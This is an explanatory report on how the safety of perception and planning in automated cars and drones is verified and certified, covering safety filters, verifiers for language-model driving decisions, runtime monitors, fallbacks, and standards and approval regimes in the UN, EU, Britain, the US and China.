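FORTRESS comes with a theorem about distance. Suppose a drone must stay 4 m from a fire and can stray up to 0.3 m from its planned route. The planner keeps every waypoint at least 4.5 m from the fire. The straight line between two waypoints can pass closer than the waypoints themselves, but it stays at least 4.3 m away if the waypoints are no more than this far apart:

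2 × √(4.5² − 4.3²) ≈ 2.65 m

The drone then stays at least 4 m from the fire, even with the 0.3 m error. Similarly, it is guaranteed to reach a goal region with a radius of 1 m if the waypoints are less than 0.7 m apart.

The proof applies only to dangers that the software has flagged. Ganai and colleagues use conformal prediction to calibrate the threshold for each danger on descriptions of safe scenes. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers. In a test on written descriptions of road scenes, one version of the software found 83% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones.

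Ganai and colleagues tested FORTRESS's planning only on drones, not on a car. In the CARLA simulator, FORTRESS produced successful, safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. A real drone also avoided model buildings with a fire, construction work and parked vehicles on their roofs, and landed on one with a garden. The researchers note that the system handles only fixed goals, whereas a car might need to merge into moving traffic.

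FORTRESS uses the meaning of a scene to set a safe distance to keep. This works well for a fire or a person on a ladder. It doesn't help with the billboard that shows a stop sign, because staying 4 m away from the picture doesn't determine whether the vehicle should obey it.

### Avoiding what a model can't predict

The safe sets described so far require equations for how the vehicle moves. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) replace the equations with a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change it. They use an approximate version of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to learn which latent states lead to failure, and a filter overrides actions that would lead to those states.

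World models can be badly wrong about situations missing from their training data. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a simulated car drove into a forbidden area that the training data didn't cover. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere, so a filter relying on this prediction could have approved driving into the area.

To prevent this, Seo and colleagues train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much they disagree. If the disagreement is above a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure and steers away from it. Conformal prediction sets the threshold, but again limits only false alarms. In a test with the simulated car, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%.

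In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. Each version made 1,000 attempts:

| Version | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter for known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter that also avoids unfamiliar states | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The filter also reduced failures when a real robot arm played Jenga. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter doesn't formally guarantee zero failures, because the reachability calculation is itself a learned approximation. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that nothing unexpected comes into view. The second assumption is very restrictive for a car.

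The fallback can also be learned. Ganai and colleagues cite work by Chakraborty and colleagues on perception failures in automated vehicles, in which a trained safety monitor triggers learned recovery plans. Training alone doesn't prove that such a plan will work, so the evidence has to come from tests.

### Checking a language model's driving decisions

A language model can also choose the car's actions, with a verifier checking each one. In *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), the model produces a ranked list of actions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". Software translates each action into a logical formula and computes the set of states the car can reach while obeying the formula and avoiding other vehicles. If the set becomes empty, the action is impossible or unsafe, and the software tries the next one. If every action fails, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

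In one recorded scene, a car was approaching a junction with traffic lights at 7.7 m/s, and the user had asked it to "drive faster". GPT-4o first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane. The software rejected this because a vehicle ahead left the reachable set empty after 2.4 seconds. It also rejected the second suggestion, to change lanes at a constant speed, but accepted the third, to slow down and stay in the lane. When Lin and colleagues added formal traffic rules, even the third suggestion failed, because the car was already too close to keep a legal distance without braking abruptly. The car then used the fail-safe trajectory and stopped.

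SANDRA's reachable sets are slightly too large, because exact ones are generally infeasible to compute. An empty set therefore rules out an action, but a real car may be unable to carry out an action whose set is non-empty. The guarantee depends on the fail-safe trajectory, which the software computes in parallel, much as in Pek's method. It also takes the predicted positions of all obstacles as given.

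Lin and colleagues tested SANDRA on recorded traffic and in a highway simulator, where they compared it with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver. These are the results for dense traffic on a four-lane highway:

| System | Runs without a collision | Time steps with fail-safe braking | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | – | 94.8 m |
| SANDRA, most likely movements of other cars | 73.3% | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
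| The same, with traffic rules | 96.7% | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SANDRA, all modelled movements of other cars | 100% | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| The same, with traffic rules | 100% | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

Allowing for every modelled movement made the largest difference, as the theory suggests. But each run lasted only six seconds, and each row is based on 30 runs from ten starting situations. SANDRA also had no collisions in two other traffic settings when it allowed for all modelled movements. Even if all 90 of those runs were independent, the collision rate could be as high as about 3% per run.

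The check took about 0.03 seconds, compared with 5.6 seconds for GPT-4o. Checking all 12 combinations of actions was also faster than waiting for the language model, so the model isn't needed to find a safe action, though it may help choose the most sensible one.

### Guards on end-to-end drivers

In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) add a similar check to the final commands of TFv6, an end-to-end network that drives in the CARLA simulator. The check uses radar data and some of the network's intermediate outputs, including detected objects and the planned path. Five rules then limit the throttle, brake and steering. They cover obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed.

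For a red light at distance d, the guard first calculates the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

v_stop = √(2ad)

With braking of 4 m/s² and 20 m to the line, the car can stop in time from at most 12.6 m/s. A car travelling at 15 m/s exceeds this limit, so the guard requires it to brake. If the network's command already satisfies every rule, the guard passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the guard replaces it with the closest command that does.

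Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the corrections as safe by construction, provided that perception reports the hazard correctly. They tested the guard on 100 routes with unusual hazards, driving each route three times. The guard reduced every kind of collision but made the car slower:

| Share of drives | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Hit a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
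| Hit a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Hit a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Drove too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The "up to 53%" reduction in collisions reported in the abstract is a drop from about 19 pedestrian collisions to 9. The scores without the guard come from a public leaderboard, so differences between the two sets of runs may have slightly affected the comparison. On familiar versions of the same routes, the share of clean drives fell from 93.3% to 92.3%.

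In one scene, the network treated a painted wall as open road, but the guard correctly braked because radar detected a solid object. But the guard would also stop the car for a red light carried on a truck if perception reported the light as relevant.

The guard also cannot prevent the network from braking needlessly for a billboard, because its longitudinal rules limit acceleration and set a minimum for braking but no maximum.

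### When stopping is the hazard

Critics of automatic fallbacks point out that stopping can cause a crash. Suppose an automated car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, and a driver approaching from behind at 30 m/s first sees it from 100 m away. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the driver needs 45 + 75 = 120 m to stop and hits the car at about 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

The experiments above provide little evidence about this danger. A drone that has landed on a roof has no traffic behind it. The other vehicles in SANDRA's highway simulator follow a standard model in which drivers adjust their speed to the car ahead, so they are probably better at avoiding a stopped car than distracted people are. Under SANDRA's formal rule against braking abruptly without a reason, any fail-safe manoeuvre counts as a reason, so a car that made an emergency stop for an obstacle that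 wasn't there would comply.

Whether a fallback is worth having depends partly on how often the monitor is wrong. The detector in the earlier example raised 112 alarms for each real anomaly it found, so 111 of them were false. Suppose that responding to a real anomaly prevents a crash one time in ten:

- If one needless stop in 100,000 causes a crash, the 111 false alarms cause about 0.001 crashes for every 0.1 prevented.
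- If one needless stop in 1,000 causes a crash, they cause about 0.11, and the monitor does more harm than good.

The same monitor could therefore be useful on quiet city streets and harmful on a motorway.

A fallback doesn't have to stop the car. Lin and colleagues suggest that on a highway the fail-safe trajectory could end by switching to a verified adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance while the car continues with the traffic. This would work very well when a billboard beside a motorway triggers the monitor, but it would be the wrong choice for a closed lane or a flooded road.

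A vehicle can also slow down first and then decide whether to continue. In one AESOP test with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm. The drone slowed, the language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone continued to its landing site. With this approach, a false alarm delays the vehicle by a few seconds, although even moderate braking carries some risk on a fast road.

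In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) propose a series of fallbacks for perception. When their anomaly monitor finds an object unlike the training data, the car switches from its neural networks to a simpler lidar system. This system groups laser points into clusters and classifies them by size and shape, for example treating a suitable rectangle as a vehicle and a cylinder as a pedestrian. More serious problems trigger a minimal-risk manoeuvre such as an emergency stop, and a remote operator can take over if the car can't resolve the situation.

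Aslam and colleagues report testing their monitors on real vehicles. Their fallback seems well suited to one of their examples, a billboard with a picture of a car, because lidar would measure a flat panel. But a vehicle can't read a sign or tell whether a traffic light is red from lidar shapes alone, so it could use this fallback for only part of the driving task.

These replies reduce needless stops, but a person or system still has to decide whether the car should continue, slow down, pull over or stop.

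### The San Francisco power cut

Remote operators can make some of these decisions, unless too many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Stalled Waymo cars blocked some junctions and added to the gridlock, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. However, the power cut caused a surge of requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in the road.

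To see how quickly such a backlog can develop, suppose a fleet has 300 cars and ten remote workers, who each take a minute to answer a request. If each car asks for help once every two hours, the workers receive 2.5 requests a minute and can easily keep up. If each car instead needs help after every five minutes of driving, up to 60 requests arrive each minute and the workers can answer only ten. They then need 30 minutes to help all 300 cars, so each car drives for five minutes and then stands still for about 25.

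Waiting a few seconds at a dark junction may well be the safest choice for one car, and it obstructs traffic only slightly, but hundreds of cars making the same choice can block buses and fire engines. A safety calculation for a single car would not account for this.

Cloud-based monitors have the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues chose K by timing 500 ordinary queries to a language model. If a whole fleet sent queries during an emergency, or the mobile network was overloaded, answers could take much longer than K, and the theorem would no longer apply. A fallback that runs entirely on the car avoids this delay but can still make every car stop at once.

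After the power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should prevent many of the same requests in another outage, but an earthquake or a citywide evacuation could still confuse the whole fleet in a different way.

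## What certification asks for and where the evidence falls short

Before a car can drive itself on public roads, someone has to decide whether the evidence for its safety is good enough. Standards specify what evidence developers should gather, and laws determine who judges it. Neither currently requires a proof that the car interprets scenes correctly.

### Four standards that cover perception

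ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous) and controllability (C1 to C3, how hard the event is to control). The ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the lookup table, which amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower is QM.

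A failed chip could make a driverless car brake hard on a busy motorway. If this hazard is rated S3 for severity, E4 for exposure and C3 for controllability, the total is 10 and the strictest level, D, applies. At levels C and D, formal verification is one of the recommended methods for checking software, but developers can use others.

The controllability scale assumes that someone may be able to take over. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the ratings to neural networks for perception and gives false obstacles a C2 because a driver might regain control. In a robotaxi with no driver, C3 would be more appropriate and could raise the integrity level by one step.

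ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards without a fault. It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A real stop sign in plain view | A pictured stop sign that made a test car brake |
| Unknown | An odd mural that the software would ignore | A misleading scene that nobody has thought of |

Developers fix or restrict the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles for judging whether it is, and the same car can meet some of them but not others. One requires the new system to be at least as good as the one it replaces, another requires its benefits to outweigh the risks it adds, and a third requires its risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. The fourth, minimal endogenous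 mortality, requires that the system not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm warn that a QM rating can hide a hazard of this kind. Their example is a hands-off driving feature that switches on outside its operational design domain (ODD). The fault analysis rated it QM because the driver remained responsible, but the analysis under ISO 21448 found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2. They simply assumed that the resulting risk was too high, and the example doesn't show how often a QM rating hides such a hazard.

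ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish with less consensus than a full standard. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the specification recommends measures such as redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (training on altered copies of images).

UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, is built around the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Koopman led the original drafting. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the argument must address, but lets the developer choose the methods. Pavlitska and colleagues checked whether nine standards and related documents covered five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible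 outputs and lack of robustness. Only UL 4600 covered all five, though a standard can cover a weakness without setting a limit on it. ISO 26262 covered none.

A developer could therefore satisfy all four standards without any proof about the meaning of a scene.

### Who judges the evidence

In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that they belong to separate treaties. Countries recognise one another's approvals under the 1958 agreement, but not under the 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. The 1958 version, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force because the objection period announced by the United Nations runs until the end of January 2027.

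According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), a national approval authority reviews the safety case under the 1958 agreement, while a designated assessor may do so under the 1998 agreement. Regulators also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover "reasonably foreseeable conditions". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

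This approach makes sense for a technology that changes quickly, but it leaves a lot to judgement. The car must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets each manufacturer explain how it applies that comparison, without presuming that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore judge the same billboard error by different criteria. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision.

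The European Union has had its own approval rules since 2022. A national authority, or a technical service acting for it, assesses the manufacturer's documents through spot checks and tests. The European Commission requires the manufacturer's hazard analysis to cover "lack of or wrong comprehension of the vehicle environment", which describes the billboard problem quite well. It also says the values used in critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already observed, but the required scenarios have to be reasonably foreseeable. The manufacturer remains responsible for the car's safety after approval.

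In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary decide whether to authorise a car as self-driving. The car must be able to drive itself to an "acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The Act requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them instead of assigning blame, which could help with scenes that nobody foresaw. The government planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

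American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, none of which tests how an automated system interprets a scene. NHTSA doesn't approve a car before sale, but it can investigate defects and require a recall. Some states, including California, also issue permits. The UN vote did not by itself change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating all or part of a new regulation, but can give written notice that they are unable to. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and work zones, and is taking comments until July 2027.

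China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicle models may enter the market. It is preparing mandatory standards for cars that drive themselves in some or all conditions within their ODD, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 王 (2026), in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, reports that the finished draft is going through approval and includes standardised test scenarios. These scenarios should make cars easier to compare, but they cover only situations that somebody has foreseen.

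| Regime | Who judges the evidence | Main protection against unforeseen scenes |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | National approval authority | Monitoring and reporting after approval |
| European Union | National approval authority or its technical service | Hazard analysis, then monitoring |
| Britain | Transport secretary | Monitoring and no-blame investigations |
| United States | The manufacturer, then NHTSA if a defect appears | Investigation and recall |
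| China | Industry ministry | National rules still being completed |

### A safety argument for the pictured stop sign

A developer might claim to any of these judges that, on city streets with a limit of 50 km/h (about 14 m/s), the car does not stop dangerously for a picture of a stop sign. A safety argument for this claim follows, with invented numbers.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
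| 1. The car passes at most one pictured stop sign per million miles | Driving logs | Statistically bounded |
| 2. The software mistakes at most 0.03% of them for real signs | No mistakes on 10,000 simulated billboards | Tested |
| 3. The planner never stops for a sign labelled as a picture | Verification of the code | Proved |
| 4. The car never brakes for a sign at more than 3 m/s² | Verified limit on the brake command | Proved |
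| 5. A driver at least 7 m behind can then avoid a collision by reacting within 1.5 s and braking at 6 m/s² | Equations of motion | Proved |
| 6. At most 1% of such stops have a driver behind who is closer or slower than that | Judgement about local traffic | Assumed |
| 7. The cameras and software match those in the tests | Company records | Assumed |

Steps 4 and 5 are useful. If both cars start at 14 m/s, the driver behind closes the gap by 6.75 m before the speeds match, so a 7 m gap is enough. If the automated car instead braked at 8 m/s², the driver would need about 25 m. The braking limit applies only when the automated car brakes for a sign, so it can still brake hard for a pedestrian.

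The upper limit on dangerous stops per mile is the product of three numbers:

1/1,000,000 × 0.0003 × 0.01 = 3 × 10⁻¹²

This is one dangerous stop in about 330 billion miles, but the figure depends heavily on step 2. If the developer distrusts the simulator and uses only 170 real billboards that the fleet has passed without a mistake, the limit on misreadings rises to about 1.8%, and the overall limit rises to one dangerous stop in 5.7 billion miles. With no evidence for step 2, the car might misread every pictured sign, and the overall limit would be one dangerous stop in 100 million miles.

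The proofs can't make up for this. Step 3 starts from the label, so if perception labels a picture as a real sign, the verified code will stop the car, as specified. The claim that the car won't stop for a picture is therefore only as strong as step 2. Steps 4 to 6 limit the harm when step 2 fails, but they depend on how other people drive.

Step 2 also covers only pictures like the simulated ones, which might not include stop signs printed on the backs of vans.

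### Combining a proof with a test count

If the limits in steps 1 and 2 each hold with 95% confidence, we can be only 90% confident that both hold. The developer can correct for this by using stricter limits. But step 6 is an assumption with no confidence level, so multiplying it by the limits from steps 1 and 2 produces a number that looks more precise than it is.

There is also no agreed way to weigh simulated billboards against real ones. Counting them equally gives 10,170 trials without a mistake and an upper limit of about 0.03% on the error rate. Counting only the real ones gives a limit 60 times higher. A regulator could reasonably ask for a limit in between, but would struggle to justify any particular figure.

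One proposed remedy is to assign a degree of confidence to every claim in a safety case and use these to calculate the confidence in the conclusion. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such methods in 2017 and showed that they could produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

The alternative is expert judgement, which is roughly how the approval regimes work now. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the UN rules emphasise a safety case instead of a single performance metric. Experts can consider things that a formula leaves out, such as a simulator's poor rendering of printed surfaces. But two assessors may disagree, and neither can show that the other is wrong. Developers could help by reporting road and simulation results separately,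 so that assessors can see how much depends on the simulator.

### How many misread signs are acceptable?

No regulator has set an acceptable error rate for a monitor that checks the meaning of a scene. A developer could try to work one out from a target for total risk. In its 2022 rules, the European Commission gives an indicative target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one per 10 million hours.

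Suppose the developer allows 1% of that total, or 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, for pictured stop signs. At an average of 25 mph, a car that passes one such sign per million miles passes one every 40,000 hours. If one misreading in 10,000 kills someone, the acceptable rate of misreading is:

10⁻⁹ × 40,000 × 10,000 = 0.4

The car could therefore mistake 40% of pictured stop signs for real ones and stay within its allowance. If one misreading in 100 were fatal, the acceptable rate would be 0.4%. The acceptable rate depends almost entirely on the probability that a misreading is fatal, which nobody has measured.

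The total rate is also hard to verify. Showing that it is below 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours of driving without a death. Until now, EU law has limited each type of fully automated vehicle approved under the small-series scheme to 1,500 registrations a year. If 1,500 cars drove day and night, they would need more than two years to accumulate those hours.

The European rules also require that an automated car not increase the risk compared with human driving in any safety-relevant scenario. Human drivers almost never stop for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, so a car that did so once in 1,000 encounters might fail this comparison, even though those stops would hardly affect the number of deaths.

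In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), Koopman argues against relying on a net reduction in harm. A good average can hide a transfer of risk to a vulnerable group, such as pedestrians, and does not excuse driving that would count as negligent in a person. Under this view, a car that repeatedly drove past stopped school buses would need fixing even if its overall injury rate was excellent.

Supporters of aggregate risk can reply that if a car injures far fewer people than human drivers do, keeping it off the road because of a rare and mostly harmless error will lead to more injuries. This argument is strong, and Waymo's crash record gives it empirical support. But Waymo's own published method doesn't rely on the total alone. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, the company's 2023 paper, aims for the "absence of unreasonable risk" and examines hazards arising from the system's design, its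 driving behaviour and its operation in service.

Using both tests seems right. The test of the total protects the public from a car that is dangerous in ordinary ways, and the scenario test catches a pattern of bad driving that the total would hide. But the scenario test needs a tolerance for rare errors that cause little harm, and regulators have not agreed on one.

### Independent channels

Mobileye proposes redundancy as a way to reduce the amount of testing. In the 2017 paper that introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that developers could validate several sensing systems separately. Suppose three independent systems each make a dangerous mistake in one hour out of 100,000, and the car follows the majority. The probability that at least two are wrong in the same hour is about:

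3 × (1/100,000)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

Developers could check each system over hundreds of thousands of hours instead of billions, but only if the systems fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately from the same specification and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

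Different sensors should share fewer weaknesses than programs written from one specification, at least for physical obstacles. Lidar can detect a wall that a camera mistakes for open road. It can also help with some misleading scenes. For example, if lidar shows that a traffic light is moving along the road at 50 km/h, the light must be on a vehicle.

Lidar helps less with the pictured stop sign, because a real temporary sign mounted on a large board might look much like a billboard. The channels also need a shared rule for what counts as a valid sign, and if that rule is wrong, all three will make the same mistake. A developer could claim credit for redundancy in step 2 only after measuring how often the channels fail together on real pictures of signs.

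### Assumptions that nobody checks during driving

Some assumptions in the argument are easy to monitor. Rear sensors can measure the distance to the car behind, so the software could brake more gently when the gap is less than 7 m. The software can also check its own version number. Step 2 is much harder to monitor, because the software would have to detect its own misreading of a sign, and if it could do that, it would have avoided the error.

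The regulations rely on records and reports to reveal such mistakes later. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must monitor performance continuously and fit a system that stores safety-relevant data. The European list of events the car must record includes detected collisions, emergency manoeuvres, minimal risk manoeuvres and failures. A car can brake gently for a billboard and drive on without any of these occurring.

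The European Commission has also tested early warning measures, which regulators call safety performance indicators. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs, it used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a study of human drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. These are good results for physical danger, but the measures don't help much with a misread sign on an empty road, where the distance to other vehicles stays large.

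UL 4600 uses indicators more broadly, by linking them to claims in the safety case. For step 2, the company could log every stop at a place where its map shows no stop sign and have a person review the images. This is easy because nobody has to decide in real time. The review would measure part of what is now assumed, but it would miss the opposite mistake, in which the car dismisses a real temporary sign as a picture.

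Such monitoring finds a fault only after the public has been exposed to it. It also depends on the company to choose the indicators and investigate the results. Data recorders and government inspectors reduce this dependence, but an inspector still needs a reason to look at a particular stop.

### After a software update

Step 7 fails every time the developer changes the relevant software. A computer can rerun the simulated tests on 10,000 billboards overnight, but the 170 real encounters took 170 million miles to collect and, strictly speaking, are evidence only about the old software.

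Developers can recover some of this evidence by replaying the recorded images through the new network. If the cameras haven't changed, this works well for testing whether the network labels the images correctly. It works less well for testing the whole drive, because the new software might have slowed down earlier and seen the sign from a different position. If engineers used the recordings to train or tune the new network, a perfect score on them doesn't show how it will do on billboards it hasn't seen.

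European approval ties each car to a software identification number. When an update changes a unit's function in a way that is relevant to the regulation, that unit's identification must change. Engineers can often trace what an edit to a conventional program affects, but retraining a neural network may change its output for any image. This makes it difficult to distinguish a small update from a new system.

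The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", in which authorities would assess how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that they don't have to approve every model update again. This is practical because companies update their software too often for a full approval each time. But a well-run process can still produce a bad release, like the one behind Waymo's school-bus fault.

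End-to-end networks make the problem worse because they have no separate sign detector that an update could leave unchanged. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN drafting group to consider whether these systems need their own rules, saying that their behaviour is hard to reproduce and that the causes of accidents are hard to find.

A compromise would be to require more evidence for larger changes in behaviour. The developer could run the old and new software on the same large set of recordings and have people review every scene where the two versions' outputs differ for a sign or signal. This comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

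### Scenes still missing from the list

European authorities check whether the manufacturer's tests give "reasonable coverage" of the chosen scenarios. A company can measure how much of its own scenario list it has tested, but not how much of the world the list leaves out. Estimates of what is missing, based on anomalies seen only once, depend on how the company groups anomalies.

In September 2026, UN regulators set up a task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Sharing scenarios should help: if one company's car brakes for a stop sign on a van, others could test the same scene before their cars encounter it. But companies may be reluctant to reveal failures to competitors, and a shared list would still omit scenes that haven't yet surprised anyone.

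Staged deployment limits the harm from hazards that are still unknown. Suppose an unknown kind of scene causes a dangerous mistake once per 10 million miles, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year. A fleet of 100 cars would make that mistake about once every two years, and a fleet of 10,000 would make it about 50 times a year. The smaller fleet puts the public at less risk, but it takes much longer to find the problem. Two years without the mistake in a fleet of 100 cars would therefore be weak evidence that a fleet of 10,000 is safe.

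Koopman and Michael Wagner accept that companies will have to decide whether to deploy before they have enough crash data. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), they argue that the decision should rest on a reasonable amount of testing, sound engineering, a good safety culture and a commitment to learning from problems in service. This is realistic, although three of the four are hard to measure, and other road users have not agreed to take part in that learning.

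The European Union is expanding automated driving first where scenes are simplest. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets extra requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 cars a year for that use. The cars may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles that are in their path or cut into it.

The safe distance a car must keep depends on what its system can perceive, because the regulation bases that distance on the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The manufacturer specifies what that is. An authority would have to make sure that the manufacturer's choice includes a crawling child, because a car that can't detect one could still pass a test built around a larger object.

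Regulators regard the current rules as unfinished. The agenda for a UN working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes hazards that arise without a fault, the comparison with a competent and careful driver, and end-to-end systems.
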